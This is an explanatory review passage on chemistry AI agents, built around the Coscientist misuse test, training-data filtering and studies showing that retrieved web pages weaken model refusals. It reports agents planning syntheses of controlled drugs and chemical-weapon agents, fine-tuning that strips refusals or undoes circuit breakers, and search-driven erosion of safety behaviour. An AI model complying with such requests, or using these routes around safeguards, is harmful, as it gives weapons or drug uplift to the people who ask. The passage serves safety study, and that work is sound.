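The group's robot was an Opentrons OT-2, a liquid handler that moves small measured volumes between the wells of plastic plates. It runs Python programs that use the manufacturer's own commands. GPT-4 may have learned some of these commands in training, but it could not have learned any released after its training data ended in September 2021.

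The solution was to give the model the relevant parts of the manual. A model can take in only so much text at once, and the group capped the amount at 7,800 tokens (the fragments in which a language model reads and writes text), so Coscientist had to choose those parts from 14 sections of the manual.

It chose them with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a passage of text, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The group computed an embedding for each section in advance. When the planner asked a question, the system computed an embedding for the question too, and then looked for the sections closest to it. The usual formula for the distance between a question q and a section s is

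distance(q, s) = √((q₁ − s₁)² + (q₂ − s₂)² + …)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about heating a plate has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the section on heating has (0.8, 0.3), and the section on pipettes has (0.2, 0.9). The question is about 0.22 from the heating section and 1.06 from the pipette section, so the system picks the heating section. The planner doesn't have to guess the manual's own terms, because the match depends more on meaning than on exact words.

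The match also doesn't depend on what the user wants to make, so a question about heating a plate leads to the same section whether the plate holds food dye or a nerve agent. That section will contain instructions for setting a temperature and probably nothing about the substance. Documentation retrieval mostly helps the agent continue, whereas web search can also give it a reason to refuse.

Emerald Cloud Lab was a harder test because it has a much wider range of instruments and its own programming language, which GPT-4 had not learned. Boiko and colleagues gave the agent a guide to all the functions for running experiments. After the agent picked a function, a separate copy of GPT-4 condensed that function's documentation, keeping the exact syntax, and wrote a block of code for the planner to build on. The agent chose suitable functions in every example in the preprint. Boiko and colleagues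 do not say how they selected the examples, which therefore show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

Later work suggests that the kind of documentation an agent gets matters a great deal. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the official manuals for two business programs. The manual that helped described each kind of record and how to create or change it, which matched the agent's tasks. The other listed every available command without indicating which ones suited common tasks. With that manual, the agent chose needlessly complicated strategies and used much of its tool-call allowance on reading.

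*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for industrial robots. It retrieves information from the manufacturer's reference manual, which explains what each command means, and from 106 tested programs from a vehicle company, which serve as complete examples. The system splits a request into smaller questions, looks up each one and runs the resulting program in a simulator before any robot moves.

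Other developers have withheld parts of a manual from an agent. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that operates an atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps a surface by running a very fine tip over it. The developers feared that an agent with the full manual might change the factory settings or the calibration and damage the microscope, so they manually extracted the parts needed for experiments and gave the agent only those. The same approach could keep an agent away from functions that make misuse easier, but it offers little protection if the agent can search the web and the full manual is online.

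### A device newer than the model

The group started with easy tasks for the robot, such as drawing patterns in coloured liquid on a 96-well plate. The agent had no internet access, but its instructions included the manual's introductory page and it could look up the rest. The programs it wrote were mostly accurate.

Next the agent had to work out which of three colours was in which well without being able to see the plate. According to the preprint, it took small samples, asked for measurements of the light they absorbed, received the results as a file and wrote code to interpret them. It got the right answer, but Stoughton mentions that the researchers had to prompt it to think about how different colours absorb light.

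The most demanding experiment combined all the tools. The group asked the agent to run the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which use palladium to join carbon-containing molecules. Chemists rely on reactions of this family to make medicines. The group put chemicals on one plate and told the agent where each one was. A second plate sat on a heater-shaker. Opentrons had released this device after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised how to control it.

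The agent looked up the reactions, mainly on Wikipedia, according to Stoughton. It selected suitable chemicals from the plate, calculated the volumes and had an accurate procedure in less than four minutes. Its program for the robot then used the wrong name for the heater-shaker, so the agent consulted the manual, corrected the name and ran the program successfully.

This correction is the best evidence that retrieving documentation gave the model information it lacked. In a single run, the agent got the name wrong without the manual, then read the manual without being told to and got the name right. Boiko and colleagues call the approach "critical" for giving the agent information about the device, but they do not report how the agent performed in repeated attempts without the manual.

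The agent also used error messages to fix its code. In a separate task, it wrote a calculation that needed a software package the computer did not have. It read the error message and rewrote the calculation in basic Python. The new version ran but displayed nothing, so the agent added a command to print the answer. Neither mistake involved chemistry, but either could have stopped someone who cannot program.

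Newer models seem to make this kind of repair easily. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological laboratory skills, a language model wrote programs for an Opentrons robot to assemble pieces of DNA. Its most frequent mistakes were again inexact names, this time for types of plate, along with bad commands for the robot's gripper. It consistently corrected them in one attempt once it saw the error message, and all three laboratory runs succeeded. The model did worse in simulation, possibly because it did not always use the software it had for checking its work. In the laboratory, the researchers kept running its programs until the errors were gone.

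### How much of the experiment the agent did

The group used gas chromatography–mass spectrometry to check whether the two reactions had worked. The instrument separates the substances in a mixture, breaks up their molecules and measures the masses of the pieces, which form a pattern that a chemist can recognise. The analysis confirmed that both target products had formed but did not show how much of each. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) gives a yield of 55% for a run that Gomes showed on video.

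People did much of the work. Other chemistry groups at the university provided some of the chemicals, and one gave access to the instrument used to identify the products. Boiko analysed the samples. The Decoder reports that somebody had to change the plates by hand. The agent chose from a small set of chemicals that already included what both reactions needed, and its choices varied from run to run.

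The agent's main contribution was to turn a short request into a working procedure and robot program. This lowers what Gomes considers one of the biggest barriers to using automated laboratories, the need to know how to code. It did not make materials or a laboratory easier to obtain, and the university had already supplied both.

Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto who works on similar systems, told Chemistry World that the study was a good first step but that he wanted evidence that Coscientist was "very robust". Gomes said in the same article that the group had since run more than 1,000 reactions in a weekend. This shows that the system could work at scale, but not how often it failed. Robustness has been a problem for other laboratory agents. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, the published version of the microscope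 study, found that leading models struggled with basic tasks and sometimes departed from their instructions. Models that did well on written questions about materials operated the instrument poorly.

### The 11 harmful requests

To test for misuse, Boiko and colleagues asked the agent to make substances from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's lists of the most strictly controlled drugs (Schedules I and II) and from a list of known chemical weapons agents. They recorded whether the agent went on to research and plan the work, but did not carry out any of the syntheses.

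| What the agent did | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Produced a plan and tried to consult documentation | 4 |
| Refused after a web search | 5 |
| Refused at once | 2 |

The immediate refusals were for heroin and mustard gas, which GPT-4 recognised without searching. One of the later refusals was for codeine, a prescription painkiller that is also a controlled drug. The agent searched first, learned of codeine's connection with morphine, and then declined on the grounds that a controlled substance was involved.

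On an optimistic reading, search worked as a safeguard. The model either could not identify these five substances or did not connect them with any danger until it read a few web pages. If so, taking search away from an agent could make it more likely to help with a request that it does not recognise as harmful.

Boiko and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They describe the four plans as alarming and how the agent refused the other requests as an even greater concern. In the five cases, it had started the job before it knew what the job was, and it stopped because of what the search happened to return. That protection depends on the substance being well known, since the web has no warnings about a compound that nobody has described. It also depends on the user being honest, because the agent could not check what people told it about themselves or their purpose, and such claims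 could change its decision.

These readings are compatible because the optimistic one is about how the five requests ended, and the gloomy one is about how little it might have taken to change the outcome. The timing of a refusal also matters. An agent that refuses after two searches has probably done little harm, but a refusal is of little use if the agent discovers the hazard only after the robot has started.

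Even when Coscientist refuses early, a user may be able to read what it found before refusing, because it documents each step of its work. Duffy presents this documentation as an advantage because it makes experiments traceable. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark that includes a refusal test, has a separate category, partial disclosure, for responses that reveal relevant chemistry before they end in a refusal or the provider's safety system cuts them off. Boiko and colleagues don't count such cases separately. Some of their five refusals might be partial disclosures, although what the agent had found by then came from the open web.

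### Did search make the agent safer?

The test cannot measure the effect of search, because every request went to an agent that could search. The group would also have had to send the same requests to the agent with search switched off. The table gives three possible results of doing so and shows how each would change the interpretation of the seven refusals.

| Refusals without search (hypothetical) | Refusals with search (observed) | Apparent effect of search |
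|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 | Five more refusals |
| 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 | None |
| 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 | Four fewer refusals |

In the first row, which the optimistic reading relies on, the agent refuses only the two substances it recognised at once. This may well be close to the truth, since in the codeine run the agent changed course after reading a particular fact. But a search also gives the model another turn to reconsider the request, and that turn alone might have produced some of the refusals. A good experiment would include a condition in which the agent takes an extra step but gets an irrelevant page.

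The third row is also possible. GPT-4 might have refused all 11 requests in a plain chat window, but complied with four as the planner because it was instructed to research, calculate and carry out the reaction. In that case, the harness would have contributed as much as the search engine. Separating their effects would require a third group of runs, using the same model without the instructions or tools. Later experiments on retrieved pages make some of these comparisons with other models.

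Eleven requests is also a very small sample. The agent complied with four of them (36%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 69%, so the result is consistent with an agent that seldom helps or one that helps most of the time.

Even the missing comparison would have left some doubt about whether search made the agent refuse more often. Suppose the agent without search had refused only two requests, so that search changed the outcome in exactly five cases, always towards refusal. If search had no effect and the outcomes varied by chance, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land on the same side. Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance would produce it at most one time in 20. The outcomes probably did vary somewhat, because the group ran the model at a setting that makes its word choices more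 random. The group noticed that this made the model's suggestions for ordinary reactions volatile, and its refusals may have been volatile too.

The interval was also calculated as if the requests were a random sample, which they were not. Every substance came from an official or well-known list, so the test provides no data on new compounds. Boiko and colleagues sensibly warn that the agent would be less likely to recognise these, but this is an inference. The test also makes GPT-4 look like a poor screen, because the substances were all listed and a simple lookup like ChemCrow's, with controlled drugs added to its lists, should have stopped all 11 requests if the software identified the substances correctly.

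Nobody checked whether the four plans would have worked. The agent wrote plans and tried to look up how to execute them, so Chemistry World goes well beyond the evidence when it writes that the group's tests show that Coscientist "can produce controlled drugs and chemical weapons when prompted". The aspartame plan shows that the agent's chemistry could be wrong even for a sweetener with plenty of public documentation. Still, search clearly helped GPT-4 plan harmless syntheses, and that benefit could extend to harmful ones. The four cases count as harmful compliance but provide little evidence about uplift, since a person with the same search engine might have found the same pages.

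*onepot-Bench 0* shows what a larger test looks like. Its main refusal set has 282 target molecules, of which 50 are harmless and the rest fall into five categories, including chemical weapons agents, explosives and controlled drugs. The harmless ones matter because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Its main measure of refusal is the average over the five categories,

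refusal score = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

where each r is the share of requests in one category that the model refuses without disclosing anything first. Each category counts equally, so the 32 explosives carry as much weight as the 50 poisons. On this scale, the five refusals that came after a search would count in full only if the agent had revealed nothing on the way.

### What the *Nature* version kept, and what the group recommended

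The main text of the preprint includes a section and a figure on the misuse test. In the *Nature* version, according to Duffy, the group's investigation of whether the system could be coerced into making hazardous chemicals or controlled substances is in the supporting information, a separate document. Gomes told her he believes the benefits of AI in science far outweigh the harms, but that researchers have a responsibility to acknowledge what could go wrong and provide "solutions and fail-safes".

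By the end of 2023, Boiko and Gomes were building a startup around the technology, according to the Bradford Era. The preprint had declared no competing interests. Their commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the claims for Coscientist's abilities, but it gives less reason to doubt the misuse test, which was unlikely to help promote the technology.

*Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), a review of safety in scientific agents, credits the Coscientist work with demonstrating the risks through practical examples and calling for safeguards, and ChemCrow with building a tool that checks requests. This seems fair, since the Coscientist group identified a problem in their preprint and mostly left others to solve it, although they withheld their data, code and prompts for safety reasons.

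Boiko and colleagues recommended that specialists review and approve sensitive experiments before they are run. They suggested using a separate machine-learning model to flag potentially harmful structures before these reach the agent, mainly to catch new compounds. They also asked developers to keep the agent's data sources accurate and up to date, and to protect the system with encryption and access controls. They called on the large AI companies to make the strongest possible effort to keep their models safe, and on physical scientists to help them. They considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than a machine simply connected to the internet, because the large cloud laboratories screen and monitor what customers do.

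Human review would probably have been the most effective safeguard against the four plans, since any chemist would have recognised a listed drug or weapon. It could also catch some mistakes in harmless plans. But it takes up the time that automation is supposed to save, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of routine experiments may stop reading them carefully. Flagging harmful structures takes less of people's time but raises false alarms, as ChemCrow's similarity check does. Better data would improve the agent's chemistry for both good and bad purposes. Access controls keep strangers out but don't stop an authorised user from misusing the system.

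A later review, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), calls for separating capability from permission. The language model may propose an action, but it should not have unrestricted power to turn text into a physical experiment. Other safeguards in the system would control that step, such as identity checks, limits on which chemicals are in stock, lists of permitted actions, and an emergency stop that works independently of the model. The review adds that safety cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another.

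In the 11-request test, GPT-4 both planned the work and determined whether to refuse it, so missing information could affect both. When it failed to identify a danger, the test had no other check to stop the plan. Gomes advised keeping a person involved when Coscientist takes on new tasks with unknown risks, but the people running it were free to ignore this advice. He told Chemistry World that "absolutely nothing prevents you from running Coscientist fully autonomously".

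## Search access and models trained without hazardous knowledge

Coscientist relied entirely on GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. Another approach is to remove hazardous documents from a model's training data, so that the model never learns their contents and cannot reveal them, however a user words the request.

This is called training-data filtering, and it applies mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training is part of this later stage.

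Filtering training data appeals most to developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests and close a user's account. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither when people run the model on their own computers, and it cannot recall the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that people can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of text.

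### Removing the documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering lasts longer. They worked on biology and measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages. The first was a simple text search for about 6,000 terms that are common in hazard-related papers and rare elsewhere. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazard-related papers from ordinary biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

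The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model's training data was unfiltered. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the text search flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total. For the "weak filter" model, the team did the same for most of training, but in the last 50 billion tokens it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so differences in their scores should come from the text's content.

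| Percentage correct, from O'Brien and colleagues | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, choosing from a list of answers | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Hazard-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| General exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |

Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. In the first row, the weak filter halved the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, from 18 points to 9. In the second row, the weak filter removed over four-fifths of the margin, and the strong filter removed all of it. The second row is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model that sees all the answers together can use test-taking tricks. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. The team dropped questions that other models could answer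 from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. Across four general tests, the strong filter lowered the average score by half a point and the weak filter raised it by almost two. However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology to begin with, and these results may not hold for a far more capable model.

### Retraining the filtered models

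The team next tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of papers they had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing when it meets hazardous material. A small amount of retraining undid this protection. Even retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons undid it, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

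Filtering therefore withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the alternatives, but 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training documents to be scarcer than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That may well be true of retraining, but someone who already had the documents would have less need to retrain the model, because it could read them directly.

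### Answering from memory and from a supplied text

A model can draw on knowledge in its weights, learned in training, or on knowledge in its context, supplied by the user or a tool. Filtering the training data changes only the knowledge in its weights. To find out how much that matters, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts (short summaries of scientific papers) from the hazard-related set. The models took the test both closed-book, seeing only the questions, and open-book, seeing the abstracts as well.

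The filtered models scored close to random guessing when they answered from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract in an open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to understand text about them. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, compares the open-book test to perfect retrieval, with no irrelevant or conflicting pages.

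Search can undo part of the protection gained by filtering hazardous text out of the training data, because it can put that text back into the model's context. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because the developer cannot stop the people who run them from connecting a search engine. A company that runs its own model has more control. EleutherAI suggests that such a company could use a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. Filtering would restrict what the model can say from memory, but the company would also have to control what ordinary web search returned.

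Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them less likely to answer correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering withstands a good deal of retraining, while circuit breaking interferes with the use of supplied text. But every combination of safeguards failed when the team retrained the models and then gave them the abstracts. Circuit breaking can also hinder legitimate users, such as scientists who need a model that can read papers on a dangerous subject.

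### Whether a searchable fact was ever protected

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own concern. If a model can find the hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably offers limited uplift. Ordinary internet access is the usual baseline for uplift, and the objection seems right for a single fact on a readable page. It also applies to the open-book test, because the team asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, and such a person would hardly need a model.

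Most projects need more than one fact, so someone has to find several sources, which often requires knowing the right technical terms, and then understand and combine them. These are separate abilities. Coscientist's plan for aspartame was wrong even though its search module had returned a correct description. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) studies the use of retrieved facts as a separate problem. Its experiments use only questions that a model needs a search to answer, and include the correct documents in the search results, so poor retrieval cannot explain a wrong answer.

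A simple model shows why this matters for filtering. Suppose a project needs n facts from separate sources, and the agent finds each one with probability f and, having found it, uses it correctly with probability u. If the steps are independent,

chance of getting everything right = (f × u)ⁿ

A filtered model could do almost as well as an unfiltered one on an open-book question and still be noticeably worse at a longer task. As an invented example, suppose search finds a source for a needed fact 90% of the time (f = 0.9). If the filtered model uses the source correctly 90% of the time and the unfiltered one, with more background knowledge, 99% of the time, they succeed 81% and 89% of the time on a task that needs one fact. On a task that needs five facts, they succeed 35% and 56% of the time. Real agents can check their work and try again, which would narrow the gap.

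The filtered models remained slightly behind the unfiltered one even with the abstract, and EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may need knowledge both from training and in the prompt. Nobody in the project tested longer tasks, so how much protection filtering still provides is unknown.

For the same reason, the fact that information is public is only partly reassuring. An agent that is good at finding, understanding and combining public sources can still help a novice a great deal.

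### OpenAI's open-weight model with a browser

*Deep Ignorance* supplied the models with the relevant text, whereas a study from the same month, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), let a model browse the web. OpenAI was preparing to release two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. To estimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the larger one, the researchers tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to stop refusing and, for biology, to browse the web while it worked.

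Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing questions. How much each contributed probably differed between tests. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, so it could not have improved without losing its refusals. It seldom refused on the other three in-house biology tests, so browsing and the extra biology training more likely explain the improvement there.

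The browser hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Its main problems were poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which a web page is unlikely to fix because search helps most when a model lacks information.

Even in biology, the model with a browser fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For one of these tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used themselves and introduced errors into practical steps. These protocols are not available online, so the model could not find the answers by searching. On another test, Wallace and colleagues blocked certain websites to stop the model looking up the answers. Blocking them is sensible for measuring skill, but it leaves out some of the help an ordinary user would get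 from search.

The modified model scored below o3, an OpenAI model with private weights, on all but one of the in-house biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model had not reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. It did not give the rival models the same extra training, so their scores may understate their worst-case risk.

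The study also provides some evidence about weaker filtering. OpenAI had filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, and the same fact often appears in many documents. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the removed documents, and they say doing so might have made the model more capable.

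### What carries over to chemistry

The tests in both studies cover biology, apart from OpenAI's cybersecurity work. OpenAI included some chemistry questions in the extra training, but Wallace and colleagues measured its effects with biology tests, so the results are weak evidence about chemical risk.

The open-book result for virology almost certainly holds for chemistry too, because reading a supplied passage is a general skill. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risk that censors could use filtering, argues that a model on any subject cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the context supplies it.

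It is less clear that a filter can remove hazardous chemistry without removing much ordinary chemistry, because the same reactions and materials are used in medicine, farming and industry. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched training text for the names of chemicals associated with weapons. The names of common industrial substances appeared very often, mostly in passages unrelated to weapons. Some rarer names with a clear connection to chemical weapons appeared many times in languages other than English. A word list that included the common names would therefore delete a lot of harmless text, and an English-only filter would miss some of the hazardous text.

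Researchers at Anthropic have filtered text about chemical weapons, along with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They express this as the share of the margin over guessing that the filtered model kept:

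(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter removed a third of the measured knowledge, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues give one score for all the hazard questions, so knowledge of hazardous chemistry could have fallen by more than a third or by less. Filtering too aggressively mainly weakened the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They left for future work the question of how much of the lost ability a model would regain from text in its context.

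Work published since then mostly tries to make filtering more precise or harder to reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. This could suit chemistry, where one paragraph of a long review may be the only hazardous part. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the pretraining data and also repeatedly adjust the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. In a model with a billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took more than 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone. They tested the method on medical text and did not measure whether the model could regain the knowledge from documents it was given to read.

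*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that filtering training data is more durable for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. This suggests filtering may be less durable for chemical weapons, a niche topic within a field that developers want their models to know well. The review also leaves open whether a model can learn dangerous skills from harmless data. A model with a good grasp of organic chemistry might work out some of what a filter had removed. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has explored confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

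Filtering might also make a chemistry agent worse at recognising danger. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. They suspect this applies to behaviour and not to scientific facts. But to refuse a request for a dangerous substance, a model has to know the fact that the substance is dangerous. Their models had no chat or refusal training, so the study could not test whether filtering weakens such refusals. A filter for chemistry should probably keep the names and hazards of dangerous substances and remove only the technical detail, which is harder than removing every document that mentions them.

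Tests of standalone open-weight models give little evidence of how well they would find and combine hazardous information on the web with a search engine. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test in which developers disabled the refusals of their open-weight model family and asked it about weapons that someone might try to make at home. The answers looked realistic, but none was complete enough to follow, and none added anything to what is on the web. These results are useful evidence about what the model offers from memory.

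Chemistry agents also get much of their skill at planning syntheses from chemistry software, as the ChemToolAgent results showed. Filtering the language model's training text would not change that software, and neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the OpenAI study tested this source of ability.

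## How retrieved pages change a model's refusals

A model that starts answering a harmful request after a search could be better informed, more willing to help, or both. Since 2025, several groups have tried to separate these effects, using requests about fraud, hacking, harassment, misinformation and weapons. Chemistry is a small part of this work, so most results are about refusal in general.

In the Coscientist test, search may have revealed dangers that GPT-4 had missed. Most requests in the newer studies are openly harmful, so a retrieved page can give the model little additional reason to refuse.

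*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reported that Llama 3 refused nearly all the harmful questions it was asked on its own, but became less safe when it was given retrieved documents. Much larger models and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar change. The same documents affected different models in different ways, so the documents alone could not explain the change.

### Refusals with and without retrieval

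In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model responded to harmful prompts on its own, and then as an agent that could search Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of plainly unsafe prompts, the models refused at least 95% without tools and between 68% and 86% with Wikipedia.

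For comparison, the group tested copies of the open-weight models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. In the main comparison of refusal rates, every agent refused harmful requests at least as often as the edited copy of its model. Agents refused less often than the copies only on questions about social bias. In a side experiment, however, a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia using embeddings refused 36% of one set of harmful tasks, while the edited copy refused 54%. The paper's summary makes a broader claim, that agents built on the normal models "often behave more unsafely" than the edited copies.

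Yu and colleagues then varied how much a small Llama model retrieved. Retrieving one document from one search made the model refuse noticeably less often. Four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round, lowered refusals only slightly more. The group also improved the agent's search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents it found in a separate fact-checking test from 17% to 50%. The better queries did not make the agent less safe, and on some measures it was slightly safer.

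Better retrieval did not increase the model's compliance, as it should have if the model had complied because it was better informed. This points to a change in willingness, but the result comes from one small model, and queries that work well for fact-checking may not find better material for harmful requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to summarising information, or that instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety instructions. Their experiment does not show which explanation is correct, because every agent had both the documents and the instructions.

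### Agents that write their own searches

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that decide whether to search and what to search for. It reports that these agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as their base models, and up to three times as often after further training to answer factual questions. On a public set of 313 harmful requests, for example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers 14% of the time on its own, 27% as a search agent and 36% after the extra training.

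The increase varied between models. A Qwen model twice that size gave harmful answers to 9% of requests alone and 8% as an agent. A Mistral model's rate rose from 2% to 11%, a much larger proportional increase than the headline figure, but from a very low base.

Harmful answers were generally most common when the agent had sent a query that an automated grader judged unsafe. That doesn't show that the query caused the harm, because a model doesn't need to search in order to refuse. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the factually trained agent's rate of harmful answers only from 36% to 31%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35%, so something other than dangerous text evidently caused much of the harm.

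### The same page, delivered in different ways

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) isolated the effect of web pages by choosing which ones the models received. Their framework, AgentReveal, pairs 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

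| How the model got the page | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| The agent fetched it while handling the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The researchers pasted the same text into the request | 2.47 |
| The agent fetched it before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |

When the agent fetched the page while handling the request, 47% of responses scored 3 or higher, compared with 29% without a page. Most of the rise in the average score also appeared when the researchers pasted in the page's text, so a model doesn't need tools to be affected. But fetching the page during the request raised the average by about 0.2 points more than either of the other ways of supplying it.

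Nawal and colleagues call this extra amount commitment bias. In their explanation, a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. Coscientist's instructions made research the normal first step, which could have had the same effect.

They tested some other explanations on six of the models, using pages that directly enabled the harmful act. One was that fetching the page beforehand gives the model an extra turn, and so perhaps another chance to refuse. Adding a harmless exchange while keeping the fetch and the request together lowered the score by 0.10. Separating the fetch from the request lowered it by 0.29, so the extra turn explains at most about a third of the benefit. Putting more harmless exchanges between the fetch and the request made little further difference.

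The timing clearly matters in most of these models, although one of the eight, Granite, showed no effect, and the gap in the Qwen models shrank from 0.41 with 3 billion parameters to 0.21 with 32 billion. "Commitment" is still an interpretation of why it matters. The agent's instructions told it to fetch the page before responding, so refusing immediately meant disobeying them. When the page was already in the context, the agent could refuse without disobeying. The effect might be smaller for an agent that was free to respond first.

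### Pages that warn against the act

Nawal and colleagues also rated each page's stance towards the harmful act, from pages that oppose it to pages that directly enable it. The enabling pages produced the highest average score, 2.91. Even pages opposing the act, including safety warnings and counterarguments, produced an average of 2.25, which is 25% higher than with no page.

They describe the rise in score with a simple sum:

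rise = a + b × T + c × S

Here T is 1 if the agent fetches the page while handling the request and 0 otherwise, and S runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one. The timing effect is b = 0.22, and the difference between enabling and opposing pages is c = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched during the request raised the score by 0.45, which equals a + b, so a, the rise from having a page on the subject at all, is about 0.23.

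The actual scores don't rise as steadily as the formula implies. The models scored 2.73 with pages one step up from opposing, which mostly discuss the act without explaining how to do it. The formula predicts about 2.4 for these pages. The models scored 2.71 with pages that supplied much of what the request asked for, so the two kinds of page raised compliance by about the same amount.

The proposed explanation is that a page on the subject activates knowledge the model already has. When the researchers used unrelated pages instead, the average score fell to 1.72, close to the score with no page. This comparison, which the Coscientist test did not include, suggests that using the tool is not enough to weaken refusals, at least in these models.

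Closer analysis of two Qwen models supports the explanation. On requests where a warning page had raised compliance, the smaller model's estimated probability of beginning with a refusal fell from 83% without a page to 18% with the warning. When the researchers replaced the words for the harmful subject but kept the warning, the probability rose back to 65%. The responses often included harmful details that were not on the page, so the model must have supplied them. However, replacing the words also makes the page less relevant to the task, and the model may have refused because the page no longer seemed to support an answer.

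If this explanation is right, filtering a model's training data should help in these cases, because the model would have less hazardous knowledge to add to a harmless page. Filtering would not help when the page itself contains the answer, as the open-book tests of filtered models showed.

### Qwen models, automated graders and chosen pages

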